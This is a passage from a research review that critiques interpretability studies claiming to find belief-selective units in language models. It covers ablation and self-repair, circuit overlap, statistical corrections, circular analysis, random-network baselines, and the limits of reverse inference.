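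Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured how many units are shared between agreement of subject and verb, of determiner and noun ("these books"), and of a pronoun and the word it refers to. The units selected for different types of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% on average, while agreement units overlapped with those for other constructions by 6% to 8%. Agreement units in Russian also overlapped with those in English, by about 10%. However, agreement units overlapped by 13% with units that responded to an odd but grammatical noun or verb. Some of what the types of agreement share may therefore be a response to anything unexpected.

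There was also no significant relationship between how consistently the same units were selected for a construction and how much removing them reduced performance on it, so stable selection isn't evidence that the model uses those units. The study tested each construction only after removing that construction's own units, so it doesn't show a double dissociation either. Since the 67 sets of units are already selected, it would be straightforward to remove each set and test all the other constructions.

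### Necessary, sufficient, and for what?

At best, a loss of performance after ablation shows that the units were necessary for normal performance. It doesn't show that they are sufficient, meaning that the model could do the task with those units and little else. To test sufficiency, a researcher would keep the selected units and ablate the rest. With only the top 1% of theory-of-mind units, the model would almost certainly fail, because it also needs other units to read the question. In a fairer test, the researcher would also keep the units needed for reading and check whether adding the selected units restores belief reasoning.

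Showing that a unit is necessary also reveals little about what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). Their example is a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it disrupts the bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The sudden loss apparently disturbs other circuits that can function without the region. Ablation in a language model is always sudden, because the weights stay fixed and the model has no chance to adapt.

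Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation first and then deriving predictions that other explanations don't share. For example, if certain units represent where Anne thinks the celery is, patching in their activations from the story in which she stays should change the model's answer about where she will look, but not its answer about where the celery really is. If the units only made the last place mentioned a more likely answer, patching them would probably change both answers.

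The opposite mistake is to conclude that a unit does nothing because removing it changes nothing. Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so removing one makes no difference, and testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. He notes that nobody has yet demonstrated this exact situation in a large language model, where the contributions of components usually add together. A related effect called self-repair, in which a later component takes over when an earlier one fails, is well documented.

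*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, measured self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for a removed part, by ablating individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small language model. For many heads, later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, though ablation usually still had a small effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains one way this happens. Some heads in GPT-2 Small copy a name into the answer, and later heads push down words the model is already about to repeat. Two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small. Suppose the copying heads add 3 to the score of the right name and the suppressing heads subtract 1, leaving 2. Without the copying heads there is less to suppress, so the suppressing heads might subtract only 0.2. The score then falls from 2 to −0.2, a loss of 2.2, even though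 the copying heads had contributed 3.

Self-repair is another reason to match controls by layer, because fewer later layers can compensate for the loss of a unit near the end of the model. Issam and colleagues offer this explanation for why ablation did more damage when each English sentence followed its translation into the model's other language. The selected units shifted towards the last layers, and zeroing the selected block outputs lowered accuracy by nearly 5%. Zeroing random block outputs also did more damage than before.

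All this weakens the negative results as well as the positive ones. Jamaa and colleagues may have found no special effect from ablating theory-of-mind units because those units have no special role, or because other units compensated. Complete compensation is less likely after removing 1% of units together than after removing one head, but it's still possible.

### Does an ability have one location?

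Hanna and colleagues propose looking for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads, MLPs, the input and the output that is sufficient to perform a task. To find one, they estimated how much each connection matters and added the most important until the circuit preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They replaced activations outside the circuit with those from an altered input that calls for a different answer, rather than setting them to zero.

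They did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested grammar and word meaning, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". The other five tested uses of language, such as naming capitals or tracking objects in boxes. If grammar had a single location, the circuits for the grammatical tasks should overlap heavily.

They measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median over all pairs of tasks was 0.11, which is what two circuits of 100 connections each would score if they shared 20. Among the grammatical tasks the median was only slightly higher, at 0.15. The highest score was 0.43, for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task. Most pairs shared more than chance would predict, but there was no common location for grammar. Much of what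 the circuits shared was a set of MLPs, spread through all the layers, that every task used.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task using another task's circuit, and scored the result from 0 (no better than with the altered input) to 1 (as good as the whole model). The median score was 0.11 when both tasks were grammatical and 0.14 when neither was, but only 0.01 to 0.05 when just one was. Tasks within a group may therefore share the few connections that matter most, even though most of their connections differ.

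The team left social reasoning out of its ten tasks because models generally did it poorly. But the grammar results make it risky to assume that theory of mind has one location that a good enough contrast would find. Units that help a model predict where Anne will look may not help it recognize a lie or a joke, and a researcher can only find out by removing them and testing each ability separately.

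## Do claims of belief-selective neurons survive statistical checks and replication?

A researcher should check that a unit is selective before asking what it does. A model has so many units that some will respond differently to any two sets of stories, even if the sets differ only in their labels.

### What noise looks like

If none of the 131,072 units in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distinguished belief stories from photograph stories, about 6,550 would still pass a test at p < 0.05. With ten stories of each kind, the top 1% of units would have an average t of about 3.0. That corresponds to a gap of 1.35 standard deviations, which would look like a large effect in a bar chart.

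Because each block adds to a running sum, false positives would also tend to cluster. A single chance effect can carry forward and make many units in neighbouring layers appear selective.

One safeguard is a stricter significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00000038 for the Llama model. With ten stories of each kind, a unit would need a t of about 7.8 to pass, which is a gap of 3.5 standard deviations between the two kinds. Very few real preferences are that strong. With 240 texts of each kind, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations is enough. *Truth Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons that contribute differently to true and false answers, applies this correction to its t-tests.

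A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test, including those used to select the units. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes a Bonferroni correction for the ten attention heads in Mistral-7B that best predicted whether a belief was true. Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so if the correction covered only ten tests, it was about a hundred times too lenient.

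The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass, rather than the chance of even one. If 1,310 units passed with the limit at 5%, about 65 of them would be false positives, and the weakest would have a p of at most 0.0005. With ten stories of each kind, that means a t of at least 4.2, well above the 2.55 that marks the top 1% of pure noise.

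Researchers can also test the selected units on new stories, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did by cross-validation. Units selected from pure noise would have an average t-value of about 3 on the original stories and about 0 on the new ones. Testing on new stories also gives an estimate of the size of a real preference that isn't inflated by selection. But neither safeguard shows what the units respond to, and a unit that responds to people's names could pass both.

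### Circular analysis

Brain imaging had its own argument about selection in 2009. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and traits such as anxiety. This seemed impossible, because noise in either measurement lowers the correlation a study can observe:

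observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

With a reliability of about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for voxels, even a perfect relationship would show up as only about 0.75.

Vul and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles and got details for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the trait, kept those that passed a threshold, and then reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. To show how this inflates correlations, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. With so few people, only voxels with a correlation of at least about 0.7 could pass the threshold they used, so the reported correlation was bound to be high.

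They also compared ten days of temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 stocks and averaged the stocks that matched best. This average had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperatures, and they offered to sell readers an investment strategy based on it.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the term double dipping for selecting and analysing results with the same data. They examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 42%. In one demonstration, people viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team selected voxels using all the data, then split the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the judgement with more than 90% accuracy, but the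 same analysis of random numbers gave equivalent results. When the team selected voxels with independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and for the random numbers. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, so that effect was real but exaggerated.

Double dipping can mislead even when the selection is sound. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responds equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They found the region by contrasting A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. At a threshold of 0.05, the response to A was significantly higher than the response to B in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected five. The same error would occur in a localizer study that selected units by contrasting false beliefs with photographs, then used the same belief stories to show that the units prefer false beliefs to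 desires.

Ablation studies partly avoid the problem because they select units by activation and then measure accuracy on a separate benchmark. But a researcher can reintroduce it by making a later choice that depends on the outcome, such as grouping four models out of ten because they showed the expected drop in accuracy, or reporting only the layer or number of units with the largest effect.

### The dead salmon and the random network

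The best-known warning about multiple comparisons is a conference poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. The team scanned a dead salmon while showing it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asking it to determine what each person was feeling. At an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels responded more to photographs than to rest, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. After correction, no voxels did, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, according to the poster, and the Llama model has almost exactly as many units.

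*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon experiment with BERT, an older language model, using random weights in place of trained ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Without correction, several components of those activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

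Correction should remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. Even with random weights, each word has its own vector, so a sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". That information will also be present in new sentences, even though the network hasn't computed anything about sentiment.

The paper separates four ways for an explanation to fail. The examples in the last column apply them to localizers:

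| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example with a localizer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, or nobody corrected for the number of tests | Another ten stories would select different units |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly | The model spreads belief over thousands of coordinates, and the researcher looks for single units |
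| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two sets of units is enough to answer the question |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A difference in activation becomes "reasoning about beliefs" |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the most serious of these, because more data of the same kind doesn't help. Its example is a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node explains the output perfectly when the other is switched off. To discover that both matter, a researcher has to set one node to 1 while the input is 0.

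For the salmon problem itself, the paper proposes a direct test. Run the whole analysis on the trained network, then on many copies with random weights, and count how often a random copy does at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random copies that do as well or better) / (number of random copies + 1).

Twenty copies are enough to reach p = 0.048, and a hundred can reach 0.0099.

The researchers tried it on three probing tasks, with a hundred random copies for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The last task used the small model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of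 the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the word vectors, and by the last layers they were clearly better than the random ones.

Comparison with untrained networks is at least as important for a localizer as for a probe. Belief stories contain more names, pronouns and verbs like "thinks" than photograph stories do, so they should produce different activations even in an untrained network. A researcher could select units using half of the stories, count how many remain significant on the other half, and compare the trained model's count with the counts from a hundred randomly initialized copies.

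Passing would still clear only a low bar, which is how the paper itself describes correcting these artifacts. A trained model has also learned that names and pronouns refer to people, so its units could outperform those in the random networks without representing anyone's beliefs.

Another comparison suggested in the paper is to randomly rotate the activations at one layer, which keeps all the information but mixes it across coordinates. If the rotated coordinates yield as many belief-selective "units" as the originals, then the layer as a whole distinguishes the stories and its individual coordinates are not special.

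### Neurons for true and false beliefs

The most direct claim about belief-selective neurons in language models comes from a study that copied an experiment on people. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021, *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*) recorded 212 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of 11 people listening to short stories. In the false-belief version of one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to the cupboard. In the true-belief version, you open the jar and leave it where it is. Both versions end by asking where Tom thinks the jar is. The activity of 49 neurons (23%) distinguished true from false beliefs, while only about five would be expected to do so by chance.

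Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, gave similar stories to models with up to 40 billion parameters from the Falcon, LLaMa, Pythia and GPT-2 families. The 76 stories came in pairs, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. For each artificial neuron, which the localizer studies call a unit, they averaged the activations over the words of the question. Both versions of a story have the same question, so any difference in the average must come from the story before it. The two versions are much more closely matched than the stories about Barbara's shoes and the islands near Titan.

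In Falcon-40B, 6.3% of the units in layer 25 responded differently to true and false beliefs, the highest share in any layer of any model. In the layer where each model's share was highest, models with at least 12 billion parameters averaged 3.9% and smaller models averaged 0.6%. Models with more such units tended to answer false-belief questions better.

The study used a threshold of 0.05 for each unit and describes no correction for multiple comparisons. Fewer than the usual 5% of units should pass by chance, however, so the reported shares could still exceed chance even though most are below 5%. The chance rate is lower because the study used the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the 76 stories as unrelated, while the two versions of each story are nearly identical. The true-belief and false-belief groups are therefore much more alike than two random groups of stories would be. If units'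 values for the two versions had a correlation of 0.5, only about 0.6% of units with no preference would pass, and at 0.9 practically none would. This would also explain why Falcon-40B had no responsive units up to layer 8.

The 6.3% may be well above chance, but the study doesn't show by how much. A better estimate of the chance rate would come from randomly swapping the "true" and "false" labels within pairs, repeating the whole analysis, and counting the units that pass. Each repeat should include choosing the best layer, since the highest of many percentages will be too high on average. Larger models also tend to have more layers to choose from, which could produce part of the link between the percentage and model size.

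The team's main control was to shuffle the words of each story. This significantly lowered the share of responsive units in the large models, which shows that the units depend on more than which words occur. But shuffling also removes the plot, so the control can't separate beliefs from anything else a reader learns from a plot. In one pair of stories, Charles leaves his wallet on a counter. The wallet then falls on the floor in the false-belief version, while nobody touches it in the true-belief version. A unit that registers whether something moved would respond differently to the two.

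The experiment on people controlled for this with two kinds of stories. Some were about a picture that either still matched the scene or no longer did. Of the 49 neurons that distinguished true from false beliefs, only 11 also distinguished matching from outdated pictures, which was no more than expected by chance. In other stories, Tom watches through the window as the jar moves, so his belief about its location is true. The neurons responded to these stories as they did to other true-belief stories. The study of language models reports neither control, though both would be easy to run.

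Jamali and colleagues also trained a classifier on all the units of a layer to tell true-belief from false-belief stories. They kept both versions of each story together in either the training set or the test set, which avoids circularity. Accuracy averaged 75% for the large models, peaking at 81% for Falcon-40B, and fell to about 55% on shuffled stories. This is their best evidence, because it doesn't depend on a threshold or a selection of units. But the classifier also reached 67% in the smaller models, which answered false-belief questions at chance or worse. A layer can therefore carry information that separates the stories even when the model can't use it to answer questions about a character's beliefs.

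They then report that the responsive units differed more between true and false beliefs on stories the classifier got right than on those it got wrong (0.60 against 0.25 standard deviations). They take this as a sign that the units predict the model's theory-of-mind performance. But the classifier reads those same units, so it will do better on stories where the units differ more. Its scores don't measure whether the model itself answered correctly. In the experiment on people, the corresponding comparison used the participants' own answers, and decoding accuracy was 72% when they were right and 56% when they were wrong.

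The study did not ablate any units. It supports the claim that large models carry information that distinguishes true-belief from false-belief stories, but it doesn't establish that particular units represent beliefs or that the models use them.

### One parameter in a hundred thousand

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) did intervene, but on parameters (the weights a model learns in training) instead of activations. They report that changing as few as 0.001% of the parameters significantly impairs theory of mind. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 80,000 of them.

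To find parameters sensitive to theory of mind, the team gave each model theory-of-mind stories and used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each parameter would increase the model's error on the last word. They kept the most sensitive parameters in each weight matrix, then dropped those that were also among the most sensitive for predicting ordinary web text. They replaced the remaining ones with the average of the other weights in the matrix.

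The test stories come from a benchmark by Michal Kosinski. In some, a character holds a false belief, such as that a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" contains chocolate. The others are controls in which the character knows the truth. The table below shows the average score for each type, calculated from the detailed results in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*. Higher perplexity is worse.

| Model | False belief, before → after | Controls, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
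|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.1 → 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.2 → 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.9 → 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.1 → 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.5 → 8.2 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.8 → 7.7 |

Disturbing the selected parameters lowered the average score on all the stories by 11.7 points across the 14 models other than Jamba. Disturbing the same number of random parameters had almost no effect, so the selected ones clearly matter for something.

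The size of the drop is less certain. The team tried 25 different numbers of parameters for each model and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. It used the same test stories to choose the number and to measure the drop, which is the circularity Vul and colleagues described. The lowest of 25 independent scores would be about two standard deviations below their average by chance alone, but the sets of parameters overlap, so the bias is probably smaller. The selected fractions ranged from 0.0002% to 0.005%, before the team excluded parameters important for processing ordinary text. The team could remove the bias by choosing the fraction with half of the stories and measuring the drop on the other half.

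The damage is not specific to false beliefs either. Across the 14 models, scores fell by 8.7 points on false-belief stories and by 12.7 on the controls. False-belief scores started lower, so both fell by about a fifth of their starting values. False-belief scores fell further than control scores in only five models. The result in Llama-3-8B looks just like a loss of false-belief reasoning, but in Qwen2-7B only the control scores fell.

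Wu and colleagues also asked the models to repeat a passage word for word, and most did much worse after the change, especially with longer passages. Most models' scores also fell on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The losses were larger for subjects such as business ethics and logical fallacies than for mathematics and factual knowledge. The team interprets this pattern across subjects as a sign of a link with theory of mind. But copying a passage doesn't require theory of mind, and a model that can't reliably retrieve earlier words will struggle with any long story.

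Their own explanation of the mechanism supports the same conclusion. An attention head compares the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector. Most of these models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in both vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between query and key depends on how far apart the tokens are. The sensitive parameters are concentrated where RoPE produces the largest activations.

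Many heads also give most of their attention to the first token by default when no other token is useful, a pattern called an attention sink. At positions where the sink shifted, the change in parameters widened the average angle between the query and the first token's key from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees. The wider angle and slightly shorter vectors weaken the match by roughly a fifth, so attention moves to other tokens. In layer 10, more than 30% of the sinks shifted. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the first token, among other places.

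The damage seems to be general, though not total. Perplexity rose only slightly, but this doesn't show that language was spared, because perplexity averages over every word in a text, and nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. A model could lose much of its ability to retrieve something from several sentences back while its perplexity hardly changed. This would also explain why removing the parameters needed for ordinary text didn't protect copying.

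Jamba, which doesn't use RoPE, showed no decline with any number of parameters. This fits the explanation, but Jamba also mixes attention with a different mechanism called Mamba, so this one model can't show that RoPE makes the difference.

In an announcement of the published study, Stevens Institute of Technology (2025) quotes one of its researchers, Denghui Zhang, as saying that models form internal "beliefs" using patterns that track word positions and relationships between words. This may well be true, but models presumably use the same patterns for other tasks, such as following a recipe. To show that these parameters matter especially for theory of mind, the team could find an equally large set that is sensitive for copying text, then compare how each set affects copying and answers to belief questions.

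### Selective units may not matter

A unit that passes every statistical check may still contribute little to what the model does. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers. They measured how selectively each unit responded to one class of image, then ablated units and measured the loss of accuracy. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell when it was ablated.

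Bolei Zhou and colleagues qualified this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed, but found that it helps predict the loss on individual classes. Removing one unit might barely change overall accuracy but substantially reduce accuracy on a few classes. For theory of mind, this means a broad benchmark could miss the effect of a real belief unit, so researchers should test the exact distinction the unit appears to make. The evidence from language models is mixed. In the grammar study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, selected units mattered more than random ones on average, but a more stable selection did not predict greater damage.

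The apparent meaning of a unit can also depend on which texts a researcher uses. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for a theme. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with several datasets in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) and found that the same neuron could appear to represent one simple idea in one dataset and a different idea in another. One reason is that any dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

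Twenty stories about beliefs and photographs cover a very narrow range of text. A unit that appears selective for beliefs in these stories might respond most strongly to legal disputes or cooking instructions in a larger collection. Recording the selected units' responses to millions of varied sentences would reveal this without requiring new stories. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran a modest check of this kind by testing their language units on code and arithmetic.

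Later work has found similar illusions with newer tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study that used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into supposedly meaningful features, and found apparently interpretable ones in transformers with random weights. It also cites evidence that patching a chosen direction in a model's activations can change the output by switching on a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so interventions can also mislead researchers about what that direction represents.

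### Failed replications and missing ones

A claim that has failed replication is less credible than one that nobody has tried to replicate. The closest thing to a failed replication among these studies is the null result that Jamaa and colleagues obtained with the theory-of-mind localizer, but they did not repeat the earlier experiment exactly.

That result doesn't count against Jamali and colleagues, who compared true beliefs with false ones rather than beliefs with photographs, and never ablated anything. The 2024 study of Mistral-7B gives their classifier result some independent support, since its probes also distinguished true from false beliefs, using attention heads in a different model, but it doesn't test their claim about single units. The localizer studies also don't test the parameters that Wu and colleagues identified. The study by Wu and colleagues passed peer review and appeared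 in a journal in August 2025, but that doesn't mean anyone has replicated its result.

Repeating either experiment should take fairly little computing power. The models are public, and Jamali and colleagues ran the smaller ones on a desktop computer with one graphics card. A useful replication would fix the layer or the number of parameters in advance, use new stories, and include the case in which Tom watches through the window. A unit that responds to false beliefs should respond to that story as it does to the one in which the jar never moves, while a unit that responds to moved objects should respond as it does to the one in which Tom has left.

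## Does activity in the selected units show that a model is reasoning about minds?

A localizer measures how units respond to texts that a researcher has chosen. Anyone who wanted to use the selected units would need an inference in the opposite direction. For example, a model reads a negotiation, its theory-of-mind units become active, and an observer concludes that it is working out what the other side believes. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, set out the two directions. Forward inference goes from a mental process to the brain activity it should produce, and reverse inference goes from the activity back to the process. (Henson (2006) uses "forward inference" differently, for using patterns of activity to choose between theories of cognition.)

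The name "theory-of-mind unit" already encourages the reverse inference, because it describes a process when the evidence is often only a difference in activity.

### Why activity can be weak evidence

Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in brain-imaging papers, including his own. The reasoning has this form:

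1. Area Z was active during the task in this study.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably using process X.
3. Therefore, people use process X in this task.

One of his examples is a study of rats. The striatum, a region associated with reward, was more active when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding. This doesn't follow, because something other than reward could activate the striatum. It would follow only if the striatum was active when the rats were processing reward and at no other time.

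Activity can still be evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much. For a language model, let M mean that the model is reasoning about a mental state, and A that its theory-of-mind units are active. Then

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)].

P(M) is the prior, the probability that the model is reasoning about a mental state before anyone looks at the units. P(A | M) is how often the units are active during such reasoning, and P(A | not M) is how often they are active without it. The figures below are only illustrative:

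| Prior | Units active with mental-state reasoning | Units active without it | Probability of mental-state reasoning, given activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 5% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 40% | 12% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |

In the second row, 50 of every 1,000 texts involve mental-state reasoning. The units are active for 40 of those, but also for 380 of the other 950, so activity is a correct sign in only 40 of 420 cases. Making the units respond every time, as in the third row, barely helps. Cutting the false alarms from 40% to 5% helps much more, although an observer would still be wrong slightly more often than right. (The low prior would matter just as much for reading deception from activity, if most of a model's answers are honest.)

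A localizer gives little information about the rate of false alarms, because it compares belief stories with photograph stories and almost all the text a model processes is neither. A unit that responded to any mention of a person could therefore have a very high *t* and still be active for most biographies and football reports. Poldrack also uses the word "selectivity", but he means that a region responds more to one process than to all the others. This is a stricter standard than a preference for belief stories over photograph stories, and researchers can establish it only by testing many tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that removing their units hurt object tracking about as much as belief reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that theory-of-mind units are selective in this sense.

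### One region, several jobs

The temporo-parietal junction, the region most closely associated with belief stories, has the same problem. Tasks involving attention and memory activate it too. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, studied the region with five tasks, each performed by about 20 people. One was the standard localizer with belief and photograph stories. In the others, people:

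- recognized words they had memorized;
- judged whether a cartoon face was aware of an object;
- responded to targets that sometimes appeared on the opposite side from where an arrow had pointed;
- counted rare strings of Xs among strings of Os.

The team used a statistical method to split the activity in and around the region into components, each with its own location and time course. One component, towards the back on both sides of the brain, responded to belief stories but not significantly to photograph stories, and did not appear in the other four tasks. Another, higher up on the right, responded in all five tasks. Both passed the localizer's contrast between belief and photograph stories, so without the other four tasks, both would have looked like theory-of-mind areas.

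The shared component in this study could be several neighbouring patches of tissue rather than a single patch involved in all five tasks. No participant did more than two of the tasks, and the team analysed each task separately, then matched the components by rough location and by which other brain regions they were connected to.

There is also good evidence that part of the region is quite specialized. Paunov and colleagues cite studies in which the right temporo-parietal junction of adults did not respond to faces, voices, body movements or general mental effort. They call reverse inference "fallacious" and recommend locating regions separately in each person, so that researchers don't have to guess a region's function from its position. This solves the problem of finding the region, but if the region then responds to a film, the conclusion that viewers were thinking about minds still depends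 on how rarely it responds to other things. The studies showing what does not activate the region support that conclusion at least as much as the localizer does.

### When is reverse inference reasonable?

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed calculating the probabilities within a particular task. Responding to the advance online version, Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis and pointed out that he had never called reverse inference wholly fallacious. He objected that researchers nearly always use it where they don't know what to expect, rather than within one familiar task.

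The same distinction applies to a model. Suppose a researcher gives it short stories about moved objects, and half the questions ask about a character's belief and half about the object's real location. If the model reasons about beliefs whenever a question calls for it, the prior probability that it is doing so on a given question is about 50%. The researcher can also measure how often the units are active for each kind of question, so activity might be a good guide to what the model is doing. Those rates wouldn't carry over to an email or a legal contract.

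Another reply avoids the prior. As Calzavarini and Cevolani explain, the philosopher Edouard Machery would compare only how well different hypotheses predict the activity. If units were active in 80% of cases of belief reasoning and 10% of cases of object tracking, their activity would favour belief reasoning over object tracking by eight to one. This comparison is sound, but it doesn't show that belief reasoning is probable, because a third process might predict the activity better.

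Calzavarini and Cevolani separate two uses of reverse inference. The strong use is to accept an explanation because it is the best available, and the weak use is to find explanations worth testing. The weak use seems reasonable for localizers. A researcher can take a unit's response to belief stories as a reason to test the unit further, without yet claiming to know what it does.

A reliable reverse inference can also fail to identify the mechanism. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes activity that indicates a process from activity that carries it out, and argues that many studies treat evidence for the first as evidence for the second. For example, units near the end of a model might become active whenever it is about to answer "deceitful". They could reliably indicate that the model has recognized a deceitful remark, even if earlier layers did all the recognizing.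 An indicator may be enough for monitoring a model, but explaining it requires ablation or patching, and even then researchers still have to work out what operation the units perform.

### Estimating the missing rates

Poldrack estimated the rates for a real region, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He chose a cube 20 millimetres wide in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language. The cube was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8%). The ratio of the two rates, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. If the prior probability that a comparison involved language were 50%, activity in the cube would raise it to 69%. This is weak evidence by the usual convention, which treats a Bayes factor below 3 as weak and one above 10 as strong.

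The Bayes factor fell from 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube to 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one. This gives researchers some reason to examine single units or small sets instead of averaging over the top 1%, although a single coordinate of the residual stream may also carry several kinds of information.

Later databases are much larger. NeuroSynth, which Calzavarini and Cevolani describe, covers more than 14,000 studies. It automatically extracts the reported locations of activity and the terms that appear often in each paper. It then estimates how often a location is active in papers that use a term such as "pain" and in papers that don't. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) explains that combining studies matters because activity in a single study results from that study's task, so a researcher who interprets it in isolation may only be describing the task.

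A large database doesn't prevent mistakes. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain, is selective for pain. Tal Yarkoni, who created NeuroSynth, objected that their main analysis compared pain with only three other groups of terms, so terms they left out might have fit the region better. They also compared z-scores, which, like a localizer's *t*, measure the strength of the evidence for an effect but not its size.

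Another problem was that NeuroSynth sets the prior to 50% for every term, although pain appears in only 3.5% of the studies. For instance, a Bayes factor of 4 raises a 50% prior to 80%, but a 3.5% prior to only about 13%. Neither prior is necessarily right, because how often scientists study pain doesn't show how often people feel it.

For a language model, the equivalent database would record the selected units' activity on many kinds of text, with labels for what each text requires. Some texts would involve beliefs, emotions or lies. Others would describe people without mentioning their thoughts, or involve moving objects, negation, quotations, recipes or computer code. A researcher could set a threshold for "active" in advance, then calculate how often the units are active for each label. A random sample of the texts people give the model would provide a realistic prior.

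Building such a database for a language model would take far less work than building one from brain scans. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) points out that artificial networks are more accessible than brains. One model can read every text, whereas nobody in the study by Igelström and colleagues did more than two tasks. Reading 100,000 texts of 200 tokens each would take an 8-billion-parameter model roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, or about an hour on one modern graphics card. The same run could record every unit's activity, so researchers could reuse the recordings for any localizer. They would need a new database for each model, though, because coordinate 17 in one model has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in another.

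Choosing the labels would be the difficult part. Poldrack warned that categories such as "memory" and "reasoning" are too coarse to match the processes psychologists study, and "theory of mind" may be too coarse as well. Labels also describe the process a text calls for, which may differ from the one the model uses.

### Does a belief story make a model reason about beliefs?

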